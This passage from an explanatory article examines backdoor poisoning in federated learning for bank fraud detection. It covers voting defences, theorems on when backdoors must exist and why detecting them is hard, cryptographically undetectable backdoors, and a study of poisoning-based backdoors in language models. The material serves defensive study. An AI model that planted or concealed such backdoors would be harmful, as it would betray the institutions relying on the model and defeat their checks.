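In these 2023 tests, noise strong enough to stop the attack in most rounds reduced the model's accuracy by nearly half compared with plain FedAvg.

Voting can also protect training. *Deterministic Certification of Graph Neural Networks against Graph Poisoning Attacks* (2025) splits the training graphs into subgraphs, trains a separate classifier on each set of subgraphs and takes a majority vote. An attacker can corrupt more classifiers by changing more edges and nodes, so a single heavily altered graph could corrupt many of them. The server in a federation doesn't have the training data to split, but it could split the clients into groups. If 13 banks formed five groups and each group trained its own model, one dishonest bank could corrupt only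 one of the five votes, however large its trigger. However, each model would learn from only two or three banks.

### When a backdoor must exist

The negative results are about the model itself. Wang and colleagues, who introduced edge-case attacks, proved that under certain conditions a model that is vulnerable to adversarial examples can also be backdoored. The same theorem gives the bound described earlier on how much the weights must change.

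The proof changes the weights $W$ of one layer to new weights $W'$. Let $a(x)$ be the list of numbers that reaches this layer for input $x$, and let $x + \varepsilon$ be a slightly altered input that already fools the original model. The attacker needs

$$W'a(x) = W a(x) \quad \text{for ordinary inputs}$$

$$W'a(x) = W a(x+\varepsilon) \quad \text{for backdoor inputs}$$

The later layers then receive the same numbers as before for ordinary inputs, and the numbers that lead to the attacker's label for backdoor inputs. These conditions are linear equations in $W'$, and they have a solution if the lists $a(x)$ are linearly independent.

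The independence condition is strict because a layer that receives 1,000 numbers can have at most 1,000 independent lists. For such a layer, the theorem covers at most 1,000 inputs, including the ordinary ones, so it doesn't cover a bank with a million customers. It also doesn't cover GNNs, because it applies only to fully connected networks. The bank could still be vulnerable, since a backdoor can be useful without leaving every ordinary output exactly the same. The theorem shows that suitable weights exist, but not that one client can move the average to them.

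The weight change also has a lower bound, which grows as backdoor inputs become more similar to ordinary ones inside the network. This suggests that an attacker who targets customers resembling everyone else's would need a larger, more conspicuous update.

Wang and colleagues conclude that certifying a model against backdoors is at least as hard as certifying it against adversarial examples. The voting defence is consistent with this because it allows the backdoor to exist, replaces the model's single prediction with a vote, and gives a guarantee only for small changes.

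### Why detection is hard in theory

Wang and colleagues define detection as deciding whether a network $f$ differs anywhere from the correct labelling function $g$. They prove this is NP-hard by reducing 3-SAT to it. 3-SAT is the problem of deciding whether some choice of true and false values satisfies a logical formula of a certain form. The reduction turns the formula into a network that differs from $g$ somewhere exactly when such a choice exists. A fast method that found every backdoor would solve 3-SAT, so no such method exists unless P = NP.

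This result covers only the worst case, so it does not rule out a detector that catches most of the backdoors attackers actually plant. The definition is also unusual, because it counts every ordinary mistake as a backdoor and assumes the defender knows the correct label for every possible input, which no bank does.

A second result concerns searches that follow the model's gradient. Suppose an input consists of $n$ numbers drawn uniformly between 0 and 1, and a backdoor responds only when their average exceeds 3/4. A random input triggers it with probability at most $e^{-n/8}$, or about four in a million for $n = 100$. For all other inputs the response is zero, so its gradient is also zero and can't guide the search. The proof sketch by Wang and colleagues sets the threshold at 1/2, which half of all inputs exceed, but a higher threshold gives the result they state. Real transaction graphs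 aren't uniformly distributed, and a defender can use other methods, such as comparing updates or looking for unusual activations.

*Planting Undetectable Backdoors in Machine Learning Models* (2022) shows that, under standard cryptographic assumptions, a malicious trainer can deliberately plant a backdoor that no efficient test can detect. For some types of model, this holds even if the defender can inspect the weights. This trainer controls the whole training process, including its random choices, whereas a malicious bank sends only one of several updates and can't control how the others affect it. The paper recommends research on neutralising backdoors without detecting them, as a vote over subgraphs attempts to do.

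In *Poisoning-Based Backdoors Are Not Cryptographic*, Kaneko (2026) considers backdoors whose trigger rule enters training only through the labels of poisoned examples. If training on those examples teaches the model the rule, a defender with equally many labelled examples can run the same training and learn it too. An attacker who only poisons data therefore can't use false labels to plant a rule that is easy to install but infeasible to reconstruct. Kaneko confirmed this pattern in experiments on four language models.

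For banks, the result would apply most directly to a member that relabels its own graphs, and not to one that sets its model weights itself. It concerns reconstructing a trigger rule rather than detecting that one exists. The defender needs full access to the model and a representative set of graphs with and without the trigger, each correctly marked. A bank would probably have such a set only after it had caught several customers using the backdoor.
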